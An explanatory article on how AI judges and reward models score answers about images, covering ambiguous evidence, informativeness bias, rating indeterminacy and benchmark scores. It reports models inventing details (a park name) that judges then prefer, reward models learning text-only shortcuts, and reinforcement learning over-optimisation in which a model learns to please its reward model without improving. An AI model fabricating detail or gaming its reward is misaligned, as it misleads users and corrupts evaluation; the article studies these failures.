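# AI judges of multimodal answers: how reliable they are on ambiguous evidence, and why fluent wrong answers fool them

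## How AI judges turn answers about images and sound into scores and training rewards

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares answers written by other models. A multimodal judge does this for answers about an image, a sound recording, a video or a computer screen, and it has to check each answer against that evidence. Developers use such judges because people are slow and expensive graders. They use the verdicts both as test results and to train other models, so a judge that accepts wrong answers can teach those models to give them.

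In an example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a photo shows a bench in a park, and the question asks for the park's name, which appears nowhere in the picture. One model answered that the name was not visible. Another gave a name and said it was inscribed on the bench. Human annotators preferred the first answer. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), acting as the judge, was given the same photo, question, answers and grading criteria, and picked the second. When the researchers asked that same model the question without showing it the candidate answers, it replied that the image had no signs that would indicate the park's name.

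So misreading the image does not explain this verdict. Zou and colleagues say that judges often contradict their own direct answers in this way, and they give further individual cases as examples. The grading criteria may be part of the reason. Common judging prompts ask for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and only accuracy requires looking at the picture. The invented name does well on the other criteria. The researchers call the judges' preference for the more detailed answer informativeness bias.

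The case also shows why missing evidence makes judging difficult. The right answer here is an abstention, a statement that the evidence does not settle the question, and abstentions look less informative than confident replies.

### What the judge receives and returns

Most judging follows one of three formats, which *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes by their inputs and outputs. In all three, the judge's inputs include an instruction, the question and the image.

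| Format | Answers in the input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | One answer | A score and a justification |
| Pairwise comparison | Two answers to the same question | The better answer and an explanation |
| Reference-guided scoring | One answer and a known good answer | A score and a justification |

A builder can add a grading rubric to the prompt, or ask for separate scores on axes such as accuracy and relevance. The choice of format changes the judge's task. In single-answer scoring, the judge has no other answer to compare with the invented park name, so it has to check the bench unprompted. In pairwise comparison, the honest answer contradicts the invented one, which should prompt the judge to check the photo, though this did not help in the park-bench case. With a reference stating that the name is not visible, the judge would mostly be comparing two texts, but Khan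 and colleagues note that good references are often unavailable for open-ended questions.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, an early comparison of judging formats, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had AI judges rate answers from 1 to 5, choose between pairs with ties allowed, and rank whole batches, then compared the results with human judgments. The best judge in the study was GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. Its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.49. In pairs, it agreed with people 64% of the time, or 77% with ties left out. The correlation can't be compared directly with the agreement rates, but the study also found a specific weakness in scoring. Google's Gemini gave most answers about 4 points and seldom used 1 or 2, which left little difference between the scores of good and bad answers.

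For batch ranking, the study counted the edits needed to turn the judge's order into the human one. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same count but divides it by the number of answers in the batch.

In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers can bias the judge. In *MJ1* (2026), a project to train a multimodal judge, the model initially chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the correct answers were balanced between the two positions. Khan and colleagues therefore run every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time.

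The evidence can be more than a single image. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, the judge reads the last five states of the agent's run, along with the agent's written reasoning and actions, and labels the run a success or a failure.

For verdicts of the accept-or-reject kind, a single accuracy figure hides too much, and two error rates do better. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, define them as follows:

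correct rejection rate = wrong answers the judge rejects ÷ all wrong answers

false rejection rate = correct answers the judge rejects ÷ all correct answers

A good judge has a high correct rejection rate and a low false rejection rate (which they call the incorrect rejection rate). Both rates are necessary because a judge that rejects everything scores 100% on each, and only the false rejection rate shows that it is useless. Accepting the invented park name lowers the correct rejection rate, and marking the honest abstention as wrong raises the false rejection rate.

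In this experiment the judge picks one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and either of the two incorrect labels counts as a rejection. When answers came without an explanation, the 14 judges rejected on average 42.4% of the wrong answers (the correct rejection rate) and 23.3% of the right ones (the false rejection rate). These rates may not hold for easier material, because the wrong answers were mistakes that GPT-5.4 mini had made on its own on medical images, charts and pictures that tend to induce hallucination (claims about things that are not there). Such mistakes are probably harder to spot than random ones.

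### Prompted judges, trained critics and scalar reward models

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a grading prompt. Chen and colleagues built theirs this way, and asked the more capable models to analyse the answers before giving a verdict. Such a judge needs no training data, and its owner can change the criteria quickly. It also has the same tendencies as the underlying model.

A second approach trains the model to evaluate. *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) did this with a dataset of evaluation instructions covering many criteria, and the resulting model both scores single answers and ranks pairs. In *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 1,250 difficult preference pairs, learning to judge raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.7%. More recent projects, including *MJ1*, use reinforcement learning, where the judge writes out its reasoning and receives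 a reward that depends on its verdict. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also takes this approach, but trains the judge on several tasks at once because judges trained on one task transferred poorly to others.

The third kind outputs only a score. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, took a vision-language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that converts the model's internal state into a single number. Given an image, a question and an answer, the model outputs that number as the score. Scoring millions of answers this way takes little compute, but there is no critique to read when a score looks odd.

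A reward model is properly any judge whose output is used to train another model or select among its answers, though people usually use the term for this third kind. *LLaVA-Critic*, which writes its judgments in words, has also been used as a reward model.

### How a preference becomes a number

No annotator can say that an answer deserves a reward of exactly 2.0. People can say which of two answers is better, and a record of that choice is a preference label. The usual way to get from labels to numbers rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Li, Wen and colleagues write it for images. Let r(v, q, a) be the reward for answer a to question q about image v, with a⁺ the answer people chose and a⁻ the one they rejected. Then

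P(a⁺ beats a⁻) = σ( r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v, q, a⁻) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and training minimises −log P (the natural logarithm), averaged over all pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives the honest park answer 2.0 and the invented name 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the honest answer wins with a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the two rewards are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and training will push the rewards back towards the right order. The probability and loss depend only on the difference, so rewards of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 0.73. Two wrong answers could receive those rewards, so a high reward alone is not evidence that an answer is correct.

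The image is an input to this formula, but nothing in the loss forces the model to use it. Any feature that predicts the label will lower the loss, wherever it comes from. For example, in RLHF-V, a dataset of human preferences about image descriptions and answers, Li, Wen and colleagues found that the chosen answer was the longer one in 67.8% of training pairs. A reward model that ignored every picture and gave the longer answer a bonus of 0.74 would lower the average loss from 0.69, the value for random guessing, to about 0.63. That gain is small, but it takes almost no training to learn.

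Other wording patterns predict the label far more strongly. In POVID, another preference dataset, the rejected answers are good answers with errors inserted. The insertions often added descriptive detail that the question had not asked for, so such detail came to mark the bad answer. Li, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on POVID with all the images removed, and it still picked the right answer in 99.5% of held-out pairs. With images, the model scored 100%, but its accuracy on different data was in one case 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. A high score on held-out pairs from the same dataset cannot rule out a text-only shortcut, which is a pattern in the wording that predicts the label without the evidence.

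### Where the verdicts go

AI judges are most visibly used to rank models. In LLaVA-Bench, an early example, GPT-4 compared a model's answers with those of text-only GPT-4 and graded both. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that their 7-billion-parameter model reached 94.1% of text-only GPT-4's level on this benchmark. If a judge favours invented park names, a model that invents them will rank higher, and readers cannot tell this from the ranking.

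Developers also use AI judges' scores to build preference datasets. In *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4V rated answers from a pool of 12 models on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The answer with the higher average in each pair was labeled as preferred, and ties were discarded. Because the scores are averaged, a made-up answer that gets 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness beats an honest answer that gets 3 and 4, if their ethics scores are equal. The researchers also found that faithfulness scores closely matched helpfulness scores, and they suspected that one was influencing the other.

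Even so, GPT-4V's labels were informative. The researchers trained an open model on them with direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The model's perception score on MME, a benchmark of visual perception and reasoning, rose from 1,439 to 1,540. When they instead labelled the longest answer as the better one, the score fell to 1,333, so GPT-4V's labels evidently reflected more than length.

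In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers and the judge picks the one to keep, so the result depends directly on the judge's quality. Li, Wei and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between a judge's accuracy on their benchmark and the accuracy of the answers it selected on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard multimodal exam questions.

Reinforcement learning puts the most weight on the judge. The model under training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Sun and colleagues maximise

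r(image, question, answer) − β · KL(trained model ‖ initial model)

averaged over questions and answers. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. It is there to limit over-optimisation, in which a model learns to please the reward model without getting better. In preliminary runs, Sun and colleagues saw their reward model sometimes miss hallucinations in the answers it scored. Their remedy was to hand it facts in text form, such as five captions of the image, alongside the answer. *VisionThink* (2025) goes further and takes the image away from the judge altogether: a text-only model compares the answer with a known correct one and returns 0 or 1. That avoids errors of vision in the judge, but only works where somebody has already established the right answer.

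The practice is young. In September 2023, Sun and colleagues described their work as the first successful use of reinforcement learning from human feedback for multimodal models. People still supplied the labels, 10,000 preferences for $3,000, and were instructed to put avoiding hallucination first. By that December, *Silkie* (2023), the first version of the VLFeedback work, was using GPT-4V to do the labelling. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* followed in February 2024 and studied the judges themselves, using 4,414 image-instruction pairs and eleven models. The full VLFeedback paper, published in October 2024, had 399,400 preference pairs and a cost of $0.004 per sample. *Silkie* had reported 83.1% agreement between GPT-4V and people on 100 comparisons. The later paper found 76% agreement on 200 comparisons, the same rate at which the human annotators agreed with one another.

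## Deciding what the right verdict is when the evidence is ambiguous

In the VLFeedback check, people disagreed with GPT-4V no more often than they disagreed with one another. Some of the disagreements with GPT-4V are probably its mistakes, but others may come from comparisons on which two careful people would also differ. To tell them apart, somebody has to decide the right verdict before testing the judge. When the evidence is ambiguous, the right verdict depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

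### Four sources of ambiguity

In the park-bench case, the evidence doesn't contain the answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) counts a question as answerable if the evidence holds enough unambiguous information to determine one answer. The question of the park's name fails this test, so a judge should accept the abstention and reject any specific name, even one that later turns out to be right, unless something else in the picture supports it.

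The judge should also check whether the model's reason for abstaining is true. A model may be right to abstain but give a false reason, such as saying that a bright photo is too dark. MoHoBench, a set of free-form questions that can't be answered from the accompanying images, accounts for this. According to *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), it rates whether the model refused, whether the refusal was rational, and how helpful the response was overall.

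Suppose a photo of a receipt is blurred, and the last digit of the total could be a 3 or an 8. The photo still narrows the total to two values. The best answer gives both and mentions the blur. A plain refusal is worse because it withholds that information. A judge should also reject an answer that confidently gives a single figure, even though some such guesses will be correct.

Degraded evidence is hard to label because people draw the line between legible and illegible in different places. In *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), three AI judges marked hallucinations in answers about remote-sensing images (pictures of the ground taken from satellites or aircraft), and people labelled a random sample of 100 cases. The judges generally agreed more with their own majority vote than with the people. The paper attributes this to borderline cases, where the evidence is weak or a region of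 the image is ambiguous and thresholds differ. Part of the gap may also arise because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority.

Sometimes the picture is clear but the question is underspecified. A user asks what colour the car is, and the photo shows a red car and a blue one. A good answer asks which car the user means, or gives both colours. A judge should credit either response and give a lower score to an answer that says only "red".

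*Knowing When Not to Answer* would have the model abstain here too, because committing to one of several equally defensible answers is unjustified. That seems too strict for the two cars. "One is red and the other is blue" commits to neither reading and tells the user more than a refusal would. The grading criteria should state whether such an answer is acceptable, because a judge without instructions will decide case by case.

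Finally, competent people can read clear evidence differently. Suppose a sharp photo shows a man frowning at a laptop, and the question is whether he is annoyed. A clarifying question would not help. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls an instruction ambiguous when it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague when it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". By those definitions, the car question is ambiguous and this one is vague, because "annoyed" is poorly defined. The judge should accept any reading that the photo supports and reject any that it contradicts, such as that the man is asleep. If the judge has to compare "annoyed" with "concentrating", a tie is a reasonable verdict.

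Such splits also occur on items where AI judges disagree. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of text answers, 21 of which the researchers had picked because judge models disagreed about them. Agreement among the people ranged from 0.40 to 1.00 across pairs. Because most pairs were picked this way, the figures don't show how common such splits are. The raters also answered questions about single attributes of the answers. They skipped fewer of these, and the lowest agreement was 0.58. They always gave their overall preference first, which may have influenced their later ratings. Still, the result is a modest reason to ask for several narrow verdicts instead of one broad one.

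### What a 6-to-4 split does to a judge's score

Given an image of a frowning man, a model answers, "He is annoyed." Ten annotators must each accept or reject the answer, and six accept it. A judge that always returns the majority verdict agrees with 60% of the annotators' labels, which is the highest agreement possible on this item.

By contrast, when a photo plainly shows three dogs, all ten annotators accept the answer "three". A judge that agrees with 60% of the labels on a test of such items is wrong on 40% of them, while a judge with the same score on a test of items like the frowning man has made no avoidable errors. If the dataset holds only one annotator's label for each item, nobody can tell these two judges apart.

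Even with all ten labels, an evaluator still has to choose what to score a judge against. The table shows how three judges do on the frowning man example. The last column is the squared difference between the judge's and the annotators' acceptance rates, plus the squared difference between their rejection rates, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Judge's behaviour | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with individual labels | Squared distance from the 6–4 split |
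|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 100% | 60% | 0.32 |
| Accepts 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Always rejects | 0% | 40% | 0.72 |

Scoring against the majority label ranks the decisive judge highest and discards the four dissenting labels, while scoring against the distribution of labels favours the judge that reproduces the split. The distribution is the better target for the frowning man because the split is information about how people read the photo.

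The annotators' votes would be a bad target for a judge in the park bench example. If six out of ten annotators accepted the invented name, the answer would have fooled six people, and a judge that matched their votes would repeat their mistake. When the evidence doesn't contain the answer, the label should come from a careful check of the evidence, not from the vote.

A third target is the set of acceptable verdicts. The researcher asks each annotator to mark every verdict that would be reasonable, and counts a verdict as acceptable if, say, more than half of the annotators mark it. If the ten annotators each mark only the verdict they originally chose, "accept" gets six marks and "reject" gets four, so only "accept" is acceptable. But if three of those who chose "reject" also mark "accept", and two of those who chose "accept" also mark "reject", the counts are nine and six, and both verdicts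 are acceptable. The judge that always rejects is wrong in the first case and right in the second, even though the annotators' original choices split 6–4 in both.

When an item's acceptable-answer set includes both verdicts, every judge gets full marks on it, so the item can't be used to tell which judge is better. A test therefore needs plenty of items with only one acceptable verdict.

### When the agreement score picks the wrong judge

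A developer usually compares several candidate judges with human labels and keeps the one that agrees most often. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating, which they call rating indeterminacy. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, standard validation, in which raters had to choose a single rating, picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked when raters could mark every acceptable rating. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported a gap of 34% on one toxicity task with five models.

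The tasks all involved text and covered properties such as relevance, fluency and factual consistency. Each model rated every item under two prompts, one asking for a single option and the other for all reasonable options, with ten samples to estimate how its answers varied. The researchers then took the model that scored highest on a given agreement measure and tested it on two practical jobs. One was filtering, where the judge decides which outputs to block. The other was estimating what share of a system's outputs has some property, such as toxicity. The loss is the difference in performance between that model and the best one available for the job.

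The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model the set of options each person would find reasonable. They used a parameter β, the probability that a person who chose the negative option would also have found the positive one reasonable. In the frowning man example, where "reject" is the negative option, six people in ten find "accept" reasonable at β = 0. At β = 0.5, two of the four who chose "reject" also find "accept" reasonable, bringing the total to eight. A filter that passes only answers that at least 70% of people find acceptable would therefore block this answer at β = 0 but pass it at β = 0.5.

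β could be measured directly for the models because they had answered both prompts. It varied widely across judges, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries. Two raters can therefore agree on which ratings are reasonable but give different labels when forced to choose, and an agreement score counts that difference as an error by the judge. Judges also sometimes match the forced choices well despite having a different view of which ratings are reasonable.

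The damage could be large. On summary fluency, one agreement measure put GPT-3.5 Turbo first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure responsible did use the whole distribution of labels, so keeping the distribution isn't enough by itself. It was a Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by the judge's probabilities. Weighting by the human ones usually worked better:

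KL(people ‖ judge) = Σ p(label) · ln( p(label) / q(label) )

Here p is the share of people who chose a label, q is the judge's probability for it, and the sum runs over the labels. For the 6–4 split, the divergence is 0.31 if the judge gives "accept" a probability of 0.9. It rises to 1.18 at 0.99 and is infinite at 1, so this version heavily penalizes a judge for ruling out a verdict that some people gave. This version often did best among the measures that need only forced choices, but acceptable-answer sets did clearly better once β passed about 0.2 to 0.3.

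Guerdan and colleagues first advise removing the indeterminacy where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it. For a judge of multimodal answers, the natural equivalent is a defined label for "the evidence does not settle this". If the task can't be specified that fully, they recommend collecting sets of labels. A team that already has forced choices can collect both forced-choice and set ratings on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such items recovered almost all of the benefit.

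The size of the loss was estimated from simulated human sets and may well differ for judges of images. The framework also assumes a fixed list of options, so it doesn't cover scores on a continuous scale. But the mechanism requires only that raters see two reasonable verdicts and have to pick one, so the evidence doesn't have to be text.

### How judges treat abstentions

Judges recognise an abstention well when the prompt tells them what to look for. *AmbiSteer* (2026) used a language model to decide whether responses to ambiguous visual questions contained a clarifying question or a list of the possible readings. The researchers checked this judge on 100 responses from each of two datasets. In one of these, AQuA, half of the questions were unambiguous, and half of the responses to those came from a model steered towards listing alternatives, so the check included needless lists. The judge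 matched two human annotators 89% to 91% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76 to 0.80.

For text questions, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports at least 98% agreement with a human annotator, using separate grading instructions for questions with one answer, questions with several answers and ambiguous questions. Under the single-answer instructions, the judge marks "X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate is right. That rule is sensible for questions with one answer, but it would mark the best response about the two cars as incorrect, so somebody has to sort the questions by type before the judge grades them.

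*AbstentionBench* (2025), also a text benchmark, found that adding example abstentions for each scenario to the judge's prompt did not improve its verdicts. Setting the judge's temperature to 0, to remove randomness from its output, was crucial.

The park-bench judge, which used general criteria, misjudged an abstention. It was a different model judging a different question, so the contrast only suggests that explicit criteria matter. Still, a builder can easily ask the judge whether an answer abstains before asking which answer is better.

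Deciding whether an abstention was warranted is harder than spotting one. The annotators in *AmbiSteer* used the same criteria as the judge to label what a response did, which mostly requires reading the response. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had raters decide whether a response was appropriate given what was missing. On 50 items, one clinician judged 52% of the responses appropriate, and the other two human raters judged 54% and 70% appropriate. Four AI judges were each 14 to 32 percentage points more lenient than the strictest clinician. When GPT-5.5 disagreed with clinician labels, it was too lenient 16 times and too strict once.

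The judges' own rates work out at 66% to 84%, so the strictest judge would look slightly severe compared with the human who gave 70%. A study with only one human reference can therefore find a judge lenient or strict depending on whom it hired. The sample is also small, and we can only guess how far a result about missing clinical information applies to blurred photographs.

Whoever designs the scoring must also decide how many points an abstention gets. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1−t) for a wrong one. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a coin toss between the two receipt totals has an expected score of −1.

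A subtler problem arises when a system treats "not visible" as permission to rely on something else. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) had a model describe an image, then passed the description and a separate piece of text to an arbiter. They prompted the arbiter to favour the description if it contradicted the text and had a stated confidence above 0.7. If the confidence was below 0.4, or the model reported that the relevant evidence was not visible, the arbiter could rely on the text or general knowledge. This rule makes some sense for answering questions, where a caption may supply what the image lacks. In a judge built the same way, the text would be the answer under review, and if the photo didn't show the park's name, the judge would rely on the sentence about the inscription.

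### Whether a judge's confidence tracks human disagreement

A judge's confidence can mean either the chance that its verdict is correct or the share of people who would accept the answer. A judge that understood the frowning man perfectly would be close to certain that the majority accepts "annoyed", and would also estimate that 60% of people accept it. Its confidence in the verdict therefore wouldn't flag the case as one where people split. Work on calibration usually aims at the chance of being correct. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025), for example, presents a method intended to make judges of generated images confident and wrong less often, so that low-confidence verdicts can go to another model or a person. A judge could do well at that and still give no estimate of how people divide.

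In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of three multimodal judges from the probabilities they gave to each score from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a single score more than 99% probability for 83% of the answers. Its score matched the human score exactly 32.1% of the time and came within one point 70.3% of the time. LLaVA-Critic was that confident on only 25.6% of the answers, but it matched the human score exactly at almost the same rate, 32.2%. Gemini's near-certainty is therefore a poor guide to whether a person would give the same score.

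Kumar and colleagues then used a method called conformal prediction to turn the judge's five probabilities into a range that should contain the human score 90% of the time. They trained a small model on half of the human-scored answers to predict the human score from the probabilities. They also worked out how wide a range around the prediction had to be to contain 90% of the human scores, and applied this to the other half. The ranges did contain about 90% of the scores, but they were nearly useless because they were roughly three points wide on a 1-to-5 scale, for example from 1.5 to 4.5.

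The width of the ranges varied by task. For LLaVA-Critic, the ranges were narrowest (2.08 points) for questions about aesthetics and widest (3.50) for questions about infographics. People presumably disagree more about beauty than about what an infographic shows, so the wide ranges probably reflect the judge's trouble with infographics rather than human disagreement. The data can't confirm this, because only one annotator scored each answer.

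On Polaris, a captioning dataset that combines scores from several annotators, the ranges were 4.5 times narrower. Less noisy labels may explain part of the difference, but so may the fact that Polaris contains a single well-defined task. A direct test would compare the judge's probabilities with how people actually split on each item, which requires separate labels from several people.

Running the judge repeatedly is no substitute for asking several people, because a judge can apparently give consistent verdicts on questions where people disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of text judges, found that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. The paper cites human agreement of 81% on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena, two sources of chatbot comparisons.

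A panel of judges has a similar limitation. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that models with overlapping training data and similar training goals judge in similar ways, and found that averaging across more of them converges on their shared judgment rather than the human one. So if the judges agree about a blurred receipt, they may only have made the same guess.

### Tests that leave the ambiguous items out

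Controlled tests of why judges fail need a known right answer, and many get one by excluding ambiguity. Lai and Huang fix the correct answer when they construct each case. Zou and colleagues treat human preferences as free of error when they measure informativeness bias, so a judge that sides with the minority in a 6–4 split counts as wrong.

For JUPE, their benchmark of plausible explanations, Cai and colleagues removed doubtful items. They sampled about 300 questions from each of six datasets and ran several models on them. They then dropped every question that GPT-5.4 answered wrongly, or that it flagged for a low-quality image, an ambiguous question or a faulty label.

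This is a sound choice for their purpose, since nobody can show that an explanation misled a judge about an item with no right verdict, but it means that JUPE's results concern evidence that is clear enough to decide. Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with degraded images and found that explanations still swayed the judges. But the labels came from the source datasets, and none of the four permitted verdicts meant "the image is unreadable", so the experiment can't show whether judges notice when an image no longer settles the question.

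The error rates on ambiguous evidence could be higher or lower than on JUPE. A team whose users send blurred receipts has to collect blurred receipts and get several people to label each one, with "can't tell" as an option.

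## Reading benchmark scores, and why detailed wrong answers hide in them

Most teams start by looking up a judge's accuracy on a public benchmark rather than labelling their own examples, such as blurred receipts. A benchmark is a fixed set of answer pairs for which people have already marked the better answer. The accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the builders kept and what they asked the annotators to reward.

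### How the builders chose and labelled the pairs

VL-RewardBench, released in November 2024, is largely a collection of answer pairs that small judges get wrong. Li, Wei and colleagues pooled pairs from five existing preference datasets and had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times, with the answers in random order. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models misjudged in most of their attempts. People then discarded pairs with wrong labels, poor images or answers that differed only in style, leaving 932. The benchmark's other 318 pairs cover mathematics and exam questions, for which commercial models wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels and people checked them.

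This selection deliberately makes the benchmark hard. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leader at launch, scored 67.2% on the selected ones. The selection also distorts some scores. Qwen2-VL-7B got only 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right, well below chance, but it was one of the four models whose mistakes were used to select the pairs, so its score is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary pairs.

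*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers covering general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For open-ended requests, such as long captions, two randomly chosen models answered, and three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and which was better. For exam and mathematics questions, one model wrote ten answers, and the researchers paired one that reached the right result with one that didn't. Using the same model for both keeps differences in style small. Experts then discarded about 40% of these pairs because the reasoning behind the right result was flawed.

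In pilot rounds the annotators often disagreed about correctness, so the researchers told them to focus on major errors and to count major omissions as errors too. For example, "This is a photo of a person" may be true, but it fails as a detailed caption. With the clearer instructions, unanimous agreement on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Counting omissions makes sense for captions, but it means annotators could mark an answer as incorrect for leaving too much out, so some of these labels reward detail directly.

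One part of the benchmark tests abstention, using 508 pairs of answers to questions such as whether a person in a photo is rich or poor, where the right answer is "unclear". Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right answer in 94.5% of these pairs. Llama 3.2 11B did so in only 20.9%, so it usually preferred a guess.

Both benchmarks record one overall preference per pair of answers. In some newer test sets, annotators give a separate preference for each criterion, such as completeness, visual grounding and freedom from hallucination. On open-ended questions, they often find one answer more complete and the other freer of hallucination. A single label can't record that conflict, so a judge that has learned to favour completeness will be scored right or wrong depending on which answer the annotators preferred overall.

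### Scores at launch and in 2026

Newer judges have passed the launch scores. When Multimodal RewardBench launched, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place with 72.0%, just ahead of GPT-4o with 71.5%. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement of about 9% over the previous best on that benchmark, and a score of 83.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 82.2% for the previous best model, BaseReward. Its judge, trained on 929,000 preference pairs, is a reward model that outputs only a score.

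A 1.3-point lead on VL-RewardBench amounts to 16 of the 1,247 pairs in the released version. Sampling error alone gives a single score on that many pairs a margin of about two points either way. Zhang and colleagues also averaged their results over three benchmarks, and the third, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, has only 170 items, so a score on it has a margin of about six points.

Some of the progress may come from overlap with training data. VL-RewardBench took many of its pairs from public datasets that developers also use to train reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained on several of these datasets but removed the overlapping items.

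Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, even when the benchmark has the same name. The public release of Multimodal RewardBench leaves out 500 pairs about hateful memes for licensing reasons. Those pairs were hard, so dropping them raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 72.0% to about 73.2% with no change in the judge. On VL-RewardBench, some papers report accuracy over all pairs and others report the mean of three categories. About 60% of the pairs concern hallucination, so this choice greatly affects the score of a judge whose accuracy varies widely between categories. The figures below come from *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the third model, VL-MDR.

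| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 68.6% |
| VL-MDR | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 71.8% |

Skywork-VL-Reward leads IXC-2.5-Reward by almost seven points over all pairs but barely leads on the mean. IXC-2.5-Reward is the better judge of general questions, which neither summary figure shows. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports a similar spread, with 75.2% overall but 93.1% on hallucination.

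A score also depends on the benchmark. In *MSRL* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct averaged 51.7% across the categories of VL-RewardBench and 73.5% across those of Multimodal RewardBench. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports results from both pairwise tests and tests in which the judge has to pick the best of four answers. Skywork-VL-Reward scored 52.9% on one of the four-answer tests, which is well above the 25% expected from guessing but would be close to chance on a pairwise test.

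MMRB2, the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, has four tasks, which include judging generated images, edited images and reasoning. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.6% on it as a prompted judge. They also trained several reward models, each a single scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, and found that similar benchmark scores can hide differences in how well models judge hallucinations. They trained two of the layers to score real captions above copies with a changed fact. One was trained only on changes that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect, and the other only on changes that CLIP missed. The two reached similar accuracy on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points when judging hallucinations.

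Li, Fan and colleagues also found that a higher benchmark rank did not predict better best-of-N selection. This conflicts with the correlation above 0.9 that Li, Wei and colleagues reported. However, that correlation came from testing six judges that write out their verdicts on one set of exam questions, and it may not hold for models that output only a score.

### Accuracy when the worse answer is the more detailed one

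A benchmark can be divided by more than task category. Zou and colleagues divided the pairs by whether people preferred the more informative answer. To identify that answer, they gave GPT-4o the question and both answers, without the image, and asked it to choose based on helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. They told the model not to declare ties and to ignore whether the answers were true.

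In the first group of pairs, the better answer is also the more informative one. In the second, the better answer is the less informative one, as in the park-bench case. These can be called misleading pairs, because a preference for detail leads the judge to the wrong answer. Then

informativeness bias = accuracy on the first group − accuracy on misleading pairs

The researchers ran this on 7,756 comparisons from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the misleading pairs, a bias of 59.0 points. When the worse answer was more detailed, GPT-4o picked it almost three times out of four.

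Its overall accuracy was 66.5%, which looks mediocre but usable. It is that high because only about 32% of the pairs are misleading:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66.4

If half of the pairs were misleading, the same judge would score

0.5 × 85.3 + 0.5 × 26.3 = 55.8

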